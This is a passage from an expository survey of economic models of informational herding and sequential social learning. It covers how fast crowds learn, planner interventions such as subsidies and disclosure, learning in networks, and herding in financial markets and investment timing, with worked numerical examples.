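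Some ordinary kinds of evidence pass the test. Suppose that price movements average zero in both calm and turbulent markets but vary more in turbulent ones. A large movement can be arbitrarily strong evidence of turbulence, but a movement of any size is at most limited evidence of calm. Rosenberg and Vieille show that the integral is finite if the variance in turbulent markets is more than twice that in calm ones. In that case, a crowd that wrongly believes the market is calm makes a finite number of mistakes on average before it corrects itself.

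### Learning from choices compared with learning from signals

Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, measure speed by the public log odds, the logarithm of the public odds on the truth. If everyone can see all the signals, the log odds grow in proportion to the number of people, because independent pieces of evidence add. If people see only choices, the log odds always grow more slowly than that, but for any slower rate, however close, there are private signals that achieve it.

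How fast the crowd learns depends on how often strong signals occur. Once the crowd is right, each agent who follows it raises the log odds only by the chance that the agent would have broken away had the crowd been wrong. The table shows the results for several kinds of signal.

| Chance of a correct private signal with log odds of x or more | Growth of public log odds after t choices | Expected number of mistakes |
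|---|---|---|
| Any, if all signals are visible | t | Finite |
| Falls like 1/x^k | t^(1/(k+1)) | Finite |
| Falls like e^(−αx), with α below 1 | (1/α) ln t | Finite |
| Falls like e^(−x) (the uniform case) | ln t | Infinite |
| Readings with normal errors | √(ln t) | Infinite |

The last row covers the earlier example of readings that average 1 in one state and −1 in the other. Each visible reading adds 2 to the log odds on average. When only choices are visible, a thousand correct choices in a row bring the log odds to about 8.5, and a million bring them to about 12. A million such choices therefore provide about as much evidence as six readings.

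Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also study the time to learn, the point after which nobody makes another mistake. Its expected value is infinite when signals have normally distributed errors, but finite when the chance of a signal stronger than x falls like 1/x^k. Sørensen had conjectured that it was always infinite. For any private signals, the chance of at least n switches between the two actions falls geometrically with n, since each correct choice has some minimum chance of starting a run that never ends. Slow learning therefore comes from long runs rather than frequent switching, and runs are long when strong signals are rare.

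Even when the expected number of mistakes is finite, it can be very large. Kavaler (2019), in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning*, therefore looks for families of signals with a common time limit. He takes a run of k correct choices and compares the probability that the next person breaks away in each of the two states. Suppose the gap between these probabilities is always above ψ/(k + 1)^ν, for fixed ψ and ν between 0 and 1. Then, for any chosen probability below 1, there is a number of people, the same for every kind of signal in the family, after which the crowd is right for good with at least that probability. In the uniform case the gap shrinks like 1/(k + 1), which just fails the condition.

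### When people see earlier choices imperfectly

Learning can also be slow when choices vary continuously, as Vives showed in 1993, if people see each guess with a small random error. In the earlier example, where people guess a number and signals have normal errors, everyone saw the exact guesses and could recover the previous signals from them.

As public information becomes more precise, each person gives her own signal less weight, in inverse proportion to that precision. Her signal then moves her guess less, while the error in observing the guess stays the same size. The information others can extract from the guess is proportional to the square of the weight. If τ is the precision of public information, each new guess therefore adds precision proportional to 1/τ², so τ grows like the cube root of the number of guesses.

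If signals and observation errors both have a precision of 1, a thousand guesses give a public precision of about 13, compared with about 1,000 when people see the guesses exactly. Public precision grows with the cube root of the number of guesses, so doubling it takes eight times as many. Less noise raises precision but does not change this rate. Vives concludes that slow learning is robust, but that wrong herds are fragile because they depend on coarse choices and bounded signals.

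The slowdown does not occur if a fixed share of people in every period already know the truth. They have no reason to use public information, so their guesses stay equally informative forever.

### Letting the first people choose alone

Banerjee's argument for keeping early people apart is strongest when signals are bounded. In the binary model, suppose there are a million people, signals are right 70 percent of the time and ties are broken by coin toss. If the first 150 people cannot see one another's choices, they make 45 mistakes on average. Everybody after them can follow the majority, which is wrong with a probability of about one in six million. The expected total is about 45 mistakes, compared with 247,000 when everyone sees all earlier choices.

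In the uniform case the gain is much smaller. Isolating 30 people leads to an average of 7.5 mistakes, since each would be wrong a quarter of the time, while a crowd in which everyone sees only the last choice makes 12.3 mistakes in the first million without intervention.

Hiding even one choice can help when signals are mostly weak. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, give an example in which most signals are right two times in three and a few reveal the truth with certainty. If everyone sees all the choices, people follow the first person until someone with a conclusive signal contradicts the crowd, so the crowd starts out wrong about one time in three. If the second person cannot see the first choice, the third can combine two independent choices with their own signal, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to 7/27, or about 26 percent. Hiding the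 choice barely reduces the second person's chance of choosing correctly. If one signal in a thousand is conclusive, a wrong herd lasts about a thousand people, and hiding one choice cuts the expected number of mistakes from about 333 to about 259.

But isolation cannot make learning efficient in the uniform case. Rosenberg and Vieille consider people who arrive in groups. Members of a group choose simultaneously and see only the choices of earlier groups. Even if each group is twice as large as the one before, the expected wait for the first correct choice is infinite.

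### Making people use their own evidence

A planner could instead order some people to follow their private signals where others can see their choices. Ordering a fixed share of people to do so is wasteful because they keep making mistakes long after the crowd knows the answer. If one person in ten always follows a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, these people's mistakes alone make up 3 percent of all choices.

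A planner who can set each person's cutoff does better, because someone with a strong contrary signal is much more likely to appear when the crowd is wrong than when it is right. In the uniform case, suppose a person leaves the crowd only when her private belief that its choice is right is below c. She does so with probability c² if the crowd is right and about 2c if it is wrong. After 999 identical choices, c is 0.05 percent. If the planner raises it to 0.4 percent, her chance of leaving a wrong crowd rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125, while her chance of leaving a right crowd rises only from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 62,500.

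If the planner sets c at 0.4 × t^(−2/3) for person t, an infinite queue will produce about 0.6 needless departures from a correct crowd on average. The chance that the first thousand people are all wrong also falls, from 3 in 10,000 to less than one in a billion. In a 2017 working paper, Rosenberg and Vieille constructed cutoffs that make learning efficient in the uniform case. Brandl and colleagues note that a planner can also make learning efficient whenever F(x) shrinks like a power of x, by copying the behaviour of people who slightly underrate everyone else's signals.

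Planners who care more about the near future make smaller changes to the weight people put on their own signals. Suppose Vives's model of noisy guesses has only two generations, the prior and the private signals both have a precision of 1, and the second generation sees the first's guesses with an error of precision 5. People in the first generation would put a weight of 0.50 on their own signals. A planner who values the generations equally would choose 0.60, which raises the first generation's expected loss from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers the second's from 0.31 to 0.26.

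With infinitely many generations, the planner again puts more weight on private signals for any given level of public precision. In one of Vives's examples, where each period counts 95 percent as much as the one before, the planner cuts expected losses by about 25 percent. But even with the planner, public precision still grows like the cube root of time. Faster growth would require people to keep giving their own signals a fixed weight, and the losses from the resulting errors would exceed the benefit of the extra precision.

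### Paying people who are copied

Smith and colleagues study the best outcome for a planner who values later people somewhat less than earlier ones. The planner lets herds form, but only at more extreme public beliefs than selfish people would need, and waits longer when later people get more weight. Smith and Sørensen (1997) found in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, an early version of this work, that wrong herds still occur when people take full account of their successors.

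In the binary model, suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time and the planner counts each person 99 percent as much as the one before, so that everyone after a given person together counts 99 times as much as she does. When favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by seven, the crowd's choice is wrong with probability 0.265 percent. Ordering the next person to follow her own signal lowers her accuracy from 99.7 to 70 percent, an expected loss of 0.297 correct choices. Everyone after her can together gain at most 99 × 0.00265, or 0.262. The planner therefore stops giving such orders at a lead of seven or sooner, and accepts a small chance that everyone afterwards chooses wrongly.

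Smith and colleagues show that payments can lead selfish people to the same outcome, by rewarding people whose successors copy them. The payment depends on the public belief, the person's action and the next person's action, so nobody needs to know the truth to pay it. Rewarding people who are copied makes sense because the next person has an independent signal and is more likely to copy a choice that was right.

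### Blurring private signals

Less accurate private signals can also make a crowd more accurate. Brandl and colleagues mention work by Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers (2024) on a regulator who can make bounded private signals less accurate to maximize the chance of a correct herd.

In the binary model with coin tosses, if signals are right 70 percent of the time, a regulator who replaces a random 1 percent of them with blanks raises the crowd's long-run accuracy from 75.3 to 84.1 percent. The first person's choice becomes slightly weaker evidence than a real signal, so a second person with a contrary signal follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin, and others learn more from his choice. The first person's accuracy falls from 70 to 69.8 percent, the second's hardly changes, and the third's rises from 74.2 to 78.1 percent.

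Better private signals therefore do not help everyone. Giving these people exact signals instead of the blurred ones would help the first person slightly and harm everyone from the third onwards. But the size of the effect depends on people tossing a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they follow their own signals instead, the crowd is right 84.5 percent of the time with exact signals. Blurring cannot improve on that, because the public belief already contains as much evidence as two of the strongest signals.

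### What disclosure and subsidies can achieve

A planner usually cannot dictate cutoffs or alter private signals. Brandl and colleagues study a planner with two weaker tools. The planner sees all the choices, but neither the signals nor the state, and decides what to tell each person about the earlier choices. This can be everything, nothing, the last few choices or a random selection. The planner can also offer each person a subsidy for taking one of the two actions, and the offer depends only on what the planner has told that person. Everybody knows the policy and responds rationally, and signals are symmetric between the states.

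If F(x) shrinks like x^α with α below 1, learning is efficient without any help. If α is 1 or more, no disclosure policy can make it efficient without subsidies. This answers a question that Rosenberg and Vieille left open. With subsidies, efficient learning requires the planner to make offers arbitrarily close to the full value of being right, infinitely often. The expected total of all the offers is then infinite, so a planner with a finite budget cannot achieve efficient learning.

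The proof compares what the crowd learns with the mistakes it makes. First, a private signal can reduce a person's chance of error only by a limited factor, because someone misled by the public information will sometimes get a signal that agrees with it. Second, when α is at least 1 and subsidies stay below a fixed level that is less than the full value of being right, the expected change in the planner's log odds after each choice is at most a constant times the chance of a mistake. If the expected number of mistakes were finite, the total expected change in the log odds would be finite too. The planner could then never become certain of the truth, so people would keep making mistakes at a rate that does not fall to zero, which contradicts the finite expected number of mistakes.

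Hiding information does not avoid this problem, because people who know less about earlier choices reveal more of their own signals but are wrong more often. When α is below 1, strong signals are common enough for the crowd to learn a lot from each choice even when mistakes are rare.

The budget includes every subsidy the planner offers, whether or not anyone accepts it. Brandl and colleagues also prove that a planner who shows everyone all earlier choices can use subsidies to make learning efficient while keeping the expected total paid as small as desired. The planner subsidises the action the crowd rejects, and only when the public belief is extreme.

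Suppose that the first 999 people in the uniform case have all adopted, so that the public belief in adopting is 99.95 percent. To raise the next person's cutoff from 0.05 to 0.4 percent, the planner must offer her 78 percent of the value of being right if she rejects. She rejects only if her private belief is below 0.4 percent, which happens about once in 50,000 times. If she adopts despite the offer, her choice is stronger evidence for adopting than it would have been without the offer, so the public belief becomes more extreme and the next person needs a larger offer.

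Very cheap schemes take a long time to have any effect. Suppose the planner sets the lowest cutoff for person t at η × t^(−2/3), where a smaller η means smaller payments. With η = 0.01, expected payments over an endless queue total at most about a thousandth of the value of one correct choice. But in an unbroken run the subsidies do not begin until about the 125,000th person, because people's own cutoffs are higher than the planner's until then. With η = 0.4, the subsidies begin almost at once, and expected payments total at most 1.7 times the value of one correct choice. That is still small, but people must believe that the planner would pay every one of an endless series of large offers.

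The impossibility result does not cover readings with normal errors, for which F(x) shrinks faster than any power of x. Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for these readings too, because strong signals are even rarer. They also expect a fixed budget to achieve little if the planner discounts later mistakes only slightly. Nobody yet knows which disclosure policy minimises the expected number of mistakes, even for signals that make learning efficient without help.

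## Seeing only some of the earlier choices

In most of the queues described so far, everyone sees every earlier choice, but real diners and farmers usually see only a few. In 2004 Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv studied a queue in which each person sees only the choice just before hers.

Each person in their model receives a random number between −1 and 1. Action A is right if everybody's numbers add up to more than zero, and action B is right otherwise. The first person chooses A if her number is positive. If the second person sees A, he expects her number to be 1/2, so he chooses A too unless his own number is below −1/2. If the third person sees A, she expects the first two numbers to add up to 5/8, and chooses B only if her own is below −5/8. From each person to the next, the expected total m follows the rule

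m → (1 + m²)/2

and so creeps up towards 1. The chance of breaking away is (1 − m)/2, which is one in four for the second person and about one in a hundred for the hundredth. These chances fall too slowly for the switching ever to stop. On average there are about five switches among the first thousand people and twelve among the first million.

Runs of identical choices therefore tend to get longer, but each one ends abruptly. Someone who chooses B after 500 choices of A starts a new run at once, because the next person sees only that choice and cannot tell that it broke a long run.

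The endless switching depends on Çelen and Kariv's definition of the state as a total to which each new person adds. If the state is instead one of two fixed values and the signals are those of the uniform case, a crowd in which each person sees only the last choice learns the state.

### Who has to see whom

*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008; final version 2011) gives a general model of people who see only some of the earlier choices. A person's neighbourhood is the set of earlier people whose choices she sees. Each neighbourhood is drawn at random, independently of the others and of the signals, with probabilities that everybody knows. A person knows whom she sees but not whom they saw.

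Interpreting a neighbourhood can be surprisingly hard. Lobel (2009), in *Social Networks*, gives an example with eight people and signals from the uniform case. Persons 2 to 7 see only person 1, and person 8 sees all seven. Suppose persons 1 to 4 reject and persons 5 to 7 adopt. Before looking at her own signal, person 8 puts the probability that adopting is right at 96 percent, although most of the others rejected. If person 1 had adopted and the rest had chosen as before, that probability would be 4 percent. Each of persons 2 to 7 departs from person 1's choice one time in sixteen if it was right and seven times in sixteen if it was wrong. Three departures out of six are therefore strong evidence that person 1 was wrong, whichever action person 1 took.

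Because of such reversals, Acemoglu and colleagues do not try to solve for everyone's behaviour. They ask only whether the crowd learns. One obstacle to learning is that too many people, however late they act, may see only the same finite group. Suppose that everyone, however far down the queue, has a one-in-ten chance of seeing only the first ten people. At best, such a person knows those ten people's signals and her own. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, a majority of eleven is wrong 7.8 percent of the time, so late people's chance of error never falls below 0.78 percent. Better signals would lower this figure, but no finite number of inconclusive signals can bring it to zero.

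Acemoglu and colleagues call the condition that rules this out "expanding observations". For any number K, the chance that person n sees nobody beyond the first K people must tend to zero as n grows. The condition holds if everyone sees only the person just before them, or one random predecessor, or if odd-numbered people see only odd-numbered people. It also holds if everyone sees person 1 and one random predecessor, since the random predecessor is rarely among the first few people when n is large. Person 1 is then over-represented, but people know which choice is person 1's and can allow for its influence on the other. In a model by Smith and Sørensen, where people cannot tell whose choices they are seeing, such over-representation prevents learning.

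The condition can fail even if people see a few predecessors on average. Suppose person n sees each predecessor independently with probability 3/(n − 1). She sees three people on average, but about 5 percent of the time she sees nobody, however long the queue is. If the probability shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/√n, the chance of seeing nobody goes to zero and the condition holds.

### The improvement argument

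If signals are unbounded and observations expand, the crowd learns in every equilibrium. The proof begins with someone who sees one predecessor. She can always copy him, so she is at least as likely to be right as he is. If signals are unbounded, she is strictly more likely to be right, because her own signal is sometimes strong enough to justify choosing differently. In the uniform case, if he is wrong 10 percent of the time, she is wrong 9 percent.

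Someone who sees several people does at least as well as if she saw only the most accurate of them. If everyone after person 1,000 is right at least 90 percent of the time, then people far enough down the queue, who are almost certain to see someone beyond person 1,000, are right almost 91 percent of the time or more. The same argument then applies from this higher accuracy, and the improvements vanish only at 100 percent.

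With bounded signals, accuracy can stop improving early. If signals are right 70 percent of the time and the predecessor is right more often than that, copying is always best and accuracy stays where it is. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a crowd with bounded signals does not learn if nobody sees more than one earlier choice, or if everyone sees a fixed number of random predecessors. Differences in taste can also defeat the argument, because copying someone who wants something else is not a safe fallback. Lobel shows that varied tastes, which can help a crowd that sees the full history, hinder one in which each person sees a single predecessor.

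Learning can be slow even with expanding observations. In the uniform case, if everyone sees only the previous person's choice, the thousandth person is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. If everyone instead sees the choice of one random predecessor, the thousandth person is wrong 8.4 percent of the time and the millionth is still wrong 5.3 percent of the time, because a random predecessor may have chosen early, with little information.

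The argument also assumes that neighbourhoods are independent, so that seeing a particular person tells you nothing about what that person saw. In 2015 Lobel and Evan Sadler dropped this assumption and found that learning can fail even in a well-connected network. Suppose people come in ever larger groups. One random member of each group sees nobody, and the others see only the isolated member of the previous group. The chance of being isolated shrinks to zero as the groups grow, and everyone else sees somebody recent, but the person they see has seen nobody. In the uniform case, isolated people are right 75 percent of the time and those who see them are right 81 percent of the time, and these rates don't improve in later groups. Lobel and Sadler show that information still spreads if people's neighbourhoods tell them little about the rest of the network.

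### Learning from weak signals

Crowds with bounded signals can learn in some networks. In one such network, person n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all earlier choices, and others do not know who was isolated. Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time and a cascade of adoption has begun. Anyone who rejects must then be isolated, and isolated people reject 30 percent of the time if adopting is right and 70 percent if it is wrong. About 14 of the first million people are isolated, so in a cascade that began early one would expect about four rejections if adopting is right and ten if it is wrong.

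The number of isolated people grows without limit, and so does the evidence, while the chance of isolation shrinks to zero for people later in the queue. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this works for any isolation probabilities that tend to zero but have an infinite sum. But the isolation has to be random. If everyone with a prime number in the queue saw nobody, those people would keep being wrong 30 percent of the time.

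People who cooperate can learn without relying on chance. Cheng, Hann-Caruthers and Tamuz (2018), in *A Deterministic Protocol for Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, take a queue in which everyone sees all earlier choices and divide it into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 people and so on. One person in each block follows her own signal, and the signals revealed in earlier blocks determine who. Everyone else follows the majority of the revealed signals and their own. The millionth person has 20 signals to use and is wrong about 3 percent of the time. Selfish people would not keep to the scheme, because those chosen to reveal a signal would usually do better by following the majority.

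A very large population can learn from weak signals without any such scheme. In 2004 Banerjee and Drew Fudenberg studied a population so large that chance does not affect its overall behaviour. Each newcomer sees a random sample of people. Under mild assumptions, the population learns as long as each sample contains at least two people.

Seeing two earlier choices instead of one can make later generations more accurate. Suppose the members of each generation choose at the same time, signals are right 70 percent of the time, and each person sees the choices of two random members of the previous generation. If those two agree, she copies them, and if they disagree, she follows her own signal. The first generation is wrong 30 percent of the time, the second 21.6 percent, the fifth 6.2 percent and the tenth 0.5 percent. If each person saw only one earlier choice, every generation would be wrong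 30 percent of the time.

Given the same signals, a queue of individuals who each sampled two predecessors would not learn. The first hundred people might all be wrong by bad luck, and later samples would then almost always agree on the wrong action. An infinitely large generation avoids this because exactly 70 percent of its people start out right.

### Choices that share a hidden source

Seeing many people's choices is worth much less if they all learned from somebody whose choice you cannot see. Dasaratha and He (2019) isolate this effect in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*. They use signals with normal errors in Lee's problem, where each person's choice reveals her exact belief. Each person is then as accurate as someone who has seen some number of independent signals. That number need not be whole, and it depends only on the network.

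Suppose that persons 2 and 3 both see person 1, and that person 4 sees persons 2 and 3 but not person 1. In log odds, independent evidence adds up, so person 2's choice reveals the sum of signals 1 and 2, and person 3's choice reveals the sum of signals 1 and 3. Adding the two choices counts signal 1 twice. If person 4 could see person 1's choice, she could subtract it and have four full signals. Without it, her best option is to weight each choice by two thirds. Signal 1 then gets too much weight and signals 2 and 3 too little, so her information is equivalent to 3⅔ signals.

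The loss grows with the number of neighbours. If a newcomer sees a hundred people who have all seen person 1, and sees no one else, she has the equivalent of 4.96 signals, including her own, compared with 101 if the hundred had seen nobody. She would have fewer than five signals however many such neighbours she had.

Dasaratha and He's main result concerns people who arrive in generations of size K. Everyone sees d members of the previous generation, and any two people in the same generation have c neighbours in common. In the long run each generation adds

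1 + (d² − d)/(d² − d + c)

signals, which is always less than two. If everyone sees the whole previous generation, the number is 2 − 1/K, so a generation of 100 people with 100 new signals adds only 1.99.

This happens because each choice combines one new signal with a belief that the whole generation inherited. A newcomer who averages a hundred choices can remove almost all the noise in the new signals, but not the noise in the inherited belief, and she cannot separate the signals from the belief. If the inherited belief is worth 50 signals, the average of the hundred choices is worth about 52. Seeing further back helps only a little, since each generation adds fewer than four signals' worth of information even if people can see many past generations.

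Mentors can solve the problem if each newcomer also learns the private signal of one member of the previous generation, her mentor. She can subtract that signal from the mentor's choice to find the belief that generation inherited, and then subtract that belief from everyone else's choices, so almost no signals are lost.

These calculations assume that everybody knows the whole network, which favours learning. Even so, when Dasaratha and He applied their method to Facebook friendships at 100 colleges, the share of signals that got through ranged from 26 to 75 percent.

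### What it is worth to look

Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of History in Social Learning*, define the value of history as what a person gains from seeing all the earlier choices in addition to her own signal. History has no value if signals are useless or if they reveal the truth. Sato and Shimizu prove that for any signals, some mixture of these two extremes, in which each signal either reveals the truth or is blank, gives everyone in the queue at least as much value from history as the original signals do.

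The type of signal can make a large difference. With binary signals that are right 70 percent of the time and coin tosses to break ties, the fifth person is right 75.1 percent of the time. Suppose instead that 40 percent of signals reveal the truth and the rest are blank. A person alone is still right 70 percent of the time, since someone with a blank has to guess. But the fifth person is right 96.1 percent of the time, because she can be wrong only if all five signals are blank.

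If signals are blank with probability ε, history gives person i a share ε − εⁱ of the value of knowing the truth. For the tenth person, this share peaks at 70 percent, when 77 percent of signals are blank. A firm that sells access to the history can charge each person what it is worth to them, so the firm prefers private signals that are less informative than the socially best ones.

In *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation*, Song (2018) studies people who see their own signals and then decide whether to pay a fixed cost to observe some of their predecessors, and which ones. If observing is free and signals are unbounded, the crowd learns, because people choose to observe recent predecessors. If observing has a cost, people with strong signals act without looking at anyone, and some of them choose wrongly.

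In the uniform case, suppose that looking costs a tenth of the value of being right. Nobody who is more than 90 percent sure would look, even if looking revealed the truth, so long-run accuracy cannot exceed 99 percent. Song proves that a crowd reaches this kind of limit only if the number of predecessors each person may look at grows without bound. If each person may look at only one, Song's equations give a long-run accuracy of 90 percent in this example, but the paper's simplified formula gives 96 percent.

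When signals are bounded, charging people to look at earlier choices can make the crowd more accurate. In the earlier bounded example, where private beliefs lie between 25 and 75 percent, a crowd that looks for free is eventually right 75 percent of the time. If looking at all the earlier choices costs 26 percent of the value of being right, the 4 percent of people who are more than 74 percent sure don't look. Their choices keep revealing their signals, so long-run accuracy rises to 99 percent. But the other 96 percent pay to look, so the average payoff after the cost is 74 percent of the value of being right, slightly less than when looking is free.

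### Who gains from a new link

An extra link never harms the person who can now see more, because she can ignore what she sees. But it changes what others can learn from her choice. In *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) study which network is best for the last person in a finite queue with two states and two actions. Priors and signals may differ from person to person. They prove that a network is strictly best for her under some combination of priors and signals if and only if she sees everyone before her. Any pattern of links among the earlier people can therefore be the best one, and adding a single link between two of them can help or harm her. The same networks can be strictly best when the aim is to maximize a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, for any positive weights.

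A link helps later people when it reveals strong evidence. If person 1 rejects and person 2 sees this but adopts, person 3 can infer that person 2 had a very strong signal. If person 2 had not seen the rejection, her adoption could have come from an ordinary favourable signal. Noguchi and colleagues call this the overturning effect. A link does harm when it leads people to follow others instead of their own signals, which weakens what Noguchi and colleagues call the responsiveness effect.

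The balance depends on how common very strong signals are. In one family of examples, each person receives proof of the truth with probability ε and otherwise a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The first few people choose alone, and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. If ε is at most 11.8 percent, the last person in a queue of any odd length does best when everyone before her chooses alone. In a queue of three, letting person 2 see person 1's choice helps person 3 only if ε is above 31.8 percent. If ε is 10 percent, letting person 2 see that choice raises person 2's accuracy from 73 to 75.7 percent but lowers person 3's from 82.8 to 78.1 percent.

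## Prices that adjust, the option to wait and evidence that costs money

In the models so far, adopting costs the same however many people have already adopted. In a financial market, demand raises the price. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 1 or 0, and the public belief that it is worth 1 is 75 percent. A trader gets a private signal, right 70 percent of the time, that the share is worthless, so his belief falls to 56.25 percent. If the price is fixed at 1/2, he buys the share anyway, and a cascade has begun.

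If the price is 0.75, a trader with an unfavourable signal sells. A trader with a favourable signal values the asset at 0.875 and buys, so each trade reveals a signal. The same happens at any public belief. At a price of 0.99, for example, an unfavourable signal lowers a trader's valuation to 0.977, and he still sells. The price already includes all public information, so only a private signal can make a trader's valuation differ from it.

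A dealer who traded only with better-informed people would lose money, so most models add noise traders, who buy or sell for unrelated reasons such as needing cash. The dealer charges buyers the expected value of the share given that somebody wants to buy, and pays sellers its expected value given that somebody wants to sell. If half the traders in the example are noise traders, who buy or sell with equal probability, these prices are 0.82 and 0.67. Traders with signals still trade on them, so learning continues, but more slowly because each purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.33.

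*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that price adjustments prevent herding when traders have private information only about how a shock affects the asset's value. Herding returns when the dealer is also unsure whether a shock has occurred.

### When the dealer does not know there is news

Suppose that on four days in five nothing happens to a company, and its share is still worth 1/2. On the fifth there is news, and the share becomes worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. On news days half the traders have signals that are right 70 percent of the time, and the rest are noise traders. On other days all traders are noise traders. Traders with signals know that there is news, but the dealer does not.

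After three purchases in a row, a trader with an unfavourable signal thinks that the share is worth 1 with probability 0.59. The dealer suspects that the three purchases were due to chance and asks only 0.58, so the trader buys against his own signal.

All the informed traders would now buy, so another purchase gives no evidence about whether the news is good. It does make it more likely that there is news, because purchases are more common on a news day with herding than on a quiet day. The dealer's asking price rises to about 0.61, and the next trader with an unfavourable signal no longer buys. If there is news on only one day in fifty, the price adjusts more slowly and the herd can last for seven purchases.

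In Avery and Zemsky's model, herding of this kind need not distort prices, because the dealer treats trades made during a herd as weak evidence. A third uncertainty, about the quality of the traders' information, can cause significant short-run mispricing, because the dealer may mistake a herd of poorly informed traders for a group of well-informed ones.

Prices that adjust can also fail to reveal private information when trading or investing has other costs. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) cites a 1998 model by In Ho Lee in which a fixed cost of trading eventually keeps informed traders out of the market. In Chari and Kehoe's own model, people trade projects that need further investment. Once the public is so pessimistic that even a favourable signal would not make a project worth running, its price is zero and informed traders do nothing.

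### Looking for herds in markets

*Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2005) reports an experiment in which subjects received private information about an asset and traded it in turn at a price that adjusted to earlier trades. They rarely herded, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, some ignored their information and did not trade, and others traded against the market.

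Cipriani and Guarino later repeated the test with finance professionals. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* reports that the professionals also seldom herded when the price adjusted in the simple way. When subjects could not be sure whether there had been a shock, they herded more often, though less than the theory predicts, and nobody traded against the market.

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot see traders' private signals, so a run of purchases may be a herd or a common response to public news. Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, address this problem by fitting a model like the one with news days to trades in Ashland Inc., a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. They used all 252 trading days of 1995, with about 90 trades a day. They classified each trade as a purchase or a sale mainly by comparing its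 price with the dealer's quotes, and counted every 259 seconds without a trade as a decision not to trade.

They then found the parameters that made the observed sequences of trades most likely. By these estimates, there was private news on 28 percent of days, 42 percent of traders on those days were informed, and an informed trader's signal was wrong 39 percent of the time. The data clearly reject an earlier model in which informed traders are always right and so never herd.

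At these estimates, at least some informed traders would have bought against their signals in 30 percent of trading periods, and sold against them in 37 percent. But on an average news day, only 2 percent of informed traders with unfavourable signals would have bought, and only 4 percent of those with favourable signals would have sold. The proportion selling against favourable signals was above 10 percent on about one news day in nine, and its highest daily level was 29 percent. Cipriani and Guarino estimate that herding moved the price by an average of 4 percent of the share's expected value.

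These numbers depend on the model, which includes only chance, signals and herding as causes of runs of purchases or sales. Investors often split a large order into many small ones, which also produces such runs.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Investors can usually choose when to act, and each would like to see what the others do first. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) study firms that may each have an investment opportunity. Having an opportunity is a sign that the economy is strong, and other firms learn that a firm has one only if it invests.

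Lecture notes from Ohio State University set out a two-state version that is easy to solve for two firms. The economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. A firm has an opportunity to invest with probability 70 percent in a strong economy and 30 percent in a weak one. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 if the economy is strong and nothing if it is weak. A firm with an opportunity therefore expects a profit of 0.1 from investing at once.

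If the other firm is sure not to delay, the first firm does better to wait one period. Seeing the other firm invest raises its estimate of the chance of a strong economy to 84 percent. Seeing the other firm do nothing lowers the estimate to 50 percent, and the first firm stays out. Waiting brings an expected profit of 0.142, or 0.128 if a period's delay reduces profit by 10 percent. But if the other firm is sure to wait, the first firm learns nothing by waiting and does better to invest now.

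In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm with an opportunity invests at once with probability 78 percent, which makes investing and waiting equally profitable. Its expected profit is therefore 0.1, the same as if it could not see the other firm, so the cost of delay cancels out the benefit of learning. When both firms have opportunities, both wait 5 percent of the time. Each then takes the other's inaction as bad news and puts the chance of a strong economy at 58 percent, which is too low to justify investing, so neither ever does.

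Chamley and Gale find that this kind of collapse cannot happen when periods are long enough. In the example, if a delay reduces profit by more than about 30 percent, every firm with an opportunity invests at once, which reveals that it had one. Once there are enough firms, adding more doesn't change the rate of investment, because the extra firms all wait. With very many firms, investment is negligible for a while and then either surges or stops. If the firms are also patient, they almost never invest in a weak economy, but they may fail to invest in a strong one.

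Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, list long delays and sudden rushes among the patterns that look irrational but can arise when everyone is rational.

Besides the symmetric equilibrium, in which both firms behave alike, the two-firm example has one in which one firm always invests at once and the other always waits. The first still earns 0.1, and the second earns 0.128. *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching* (Wang, 2011) studies equilibria of this type in a similar model with many players, in which a small group decides first while the rest watch. If the first group has five of 1,000 players and all five invest, that is very good news, even though the other 995 have done nothing. Wang proves that every such equilibrium is more efficient than the symmetric one. When players are patient enough, herds of investment disappear in the best of these equilibria,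 while the worst resembles the standard queue. The players would have to know who is in the first group, or at least whether they are in it themselves, and the basic model gives them no way to find out.

### Rushes that survive prices and flexible amounts

Two objections to herding models are that adjusting prices reveal investors' signals and that flexible amounts of investment do too. Chari and Kehoe accept both objections when investors move in a fixed order, except that people may still wrongly stay out. But they show that when people can invest at any time, they can again wrongly rush into investment.

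In their model one investor receives a signal in each period, and everyone sees how much others invest. Suppose the good and bad states are equally likely at first, and signals are right 70 percent of the time. A project returns 2.2 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, each period of delay lowers its return by 1 percent, and a safe asset returns 1. Investors without signals wait at first, but an investor who receives a favourable signal invests at once.

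The others are now 70 percent sure of the good state. If they invest immediately, their expected return is 1.54. If they could first see up to two more signals, it would be 1.59. But everyone else is investing too, so waiting would reveal nothing more and would only cost money. Everyone therefore invests based on one signal, and investing is a mistake 30 percent of the time.

Letting people choose how much to invest does not prevent the rush, because nobody is left to learn from the amounts. For this result, Chari and Kehoe need to assume that the benefit of waiting to choose a better amount is small compared with the cost of delay. Prices do not prevent the rush either, because each investor in their model already owns a project and can run it without trading. Investment in the model is also irreversible, so the result applies better to factories than to shares, which an investor can sell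 the next day.

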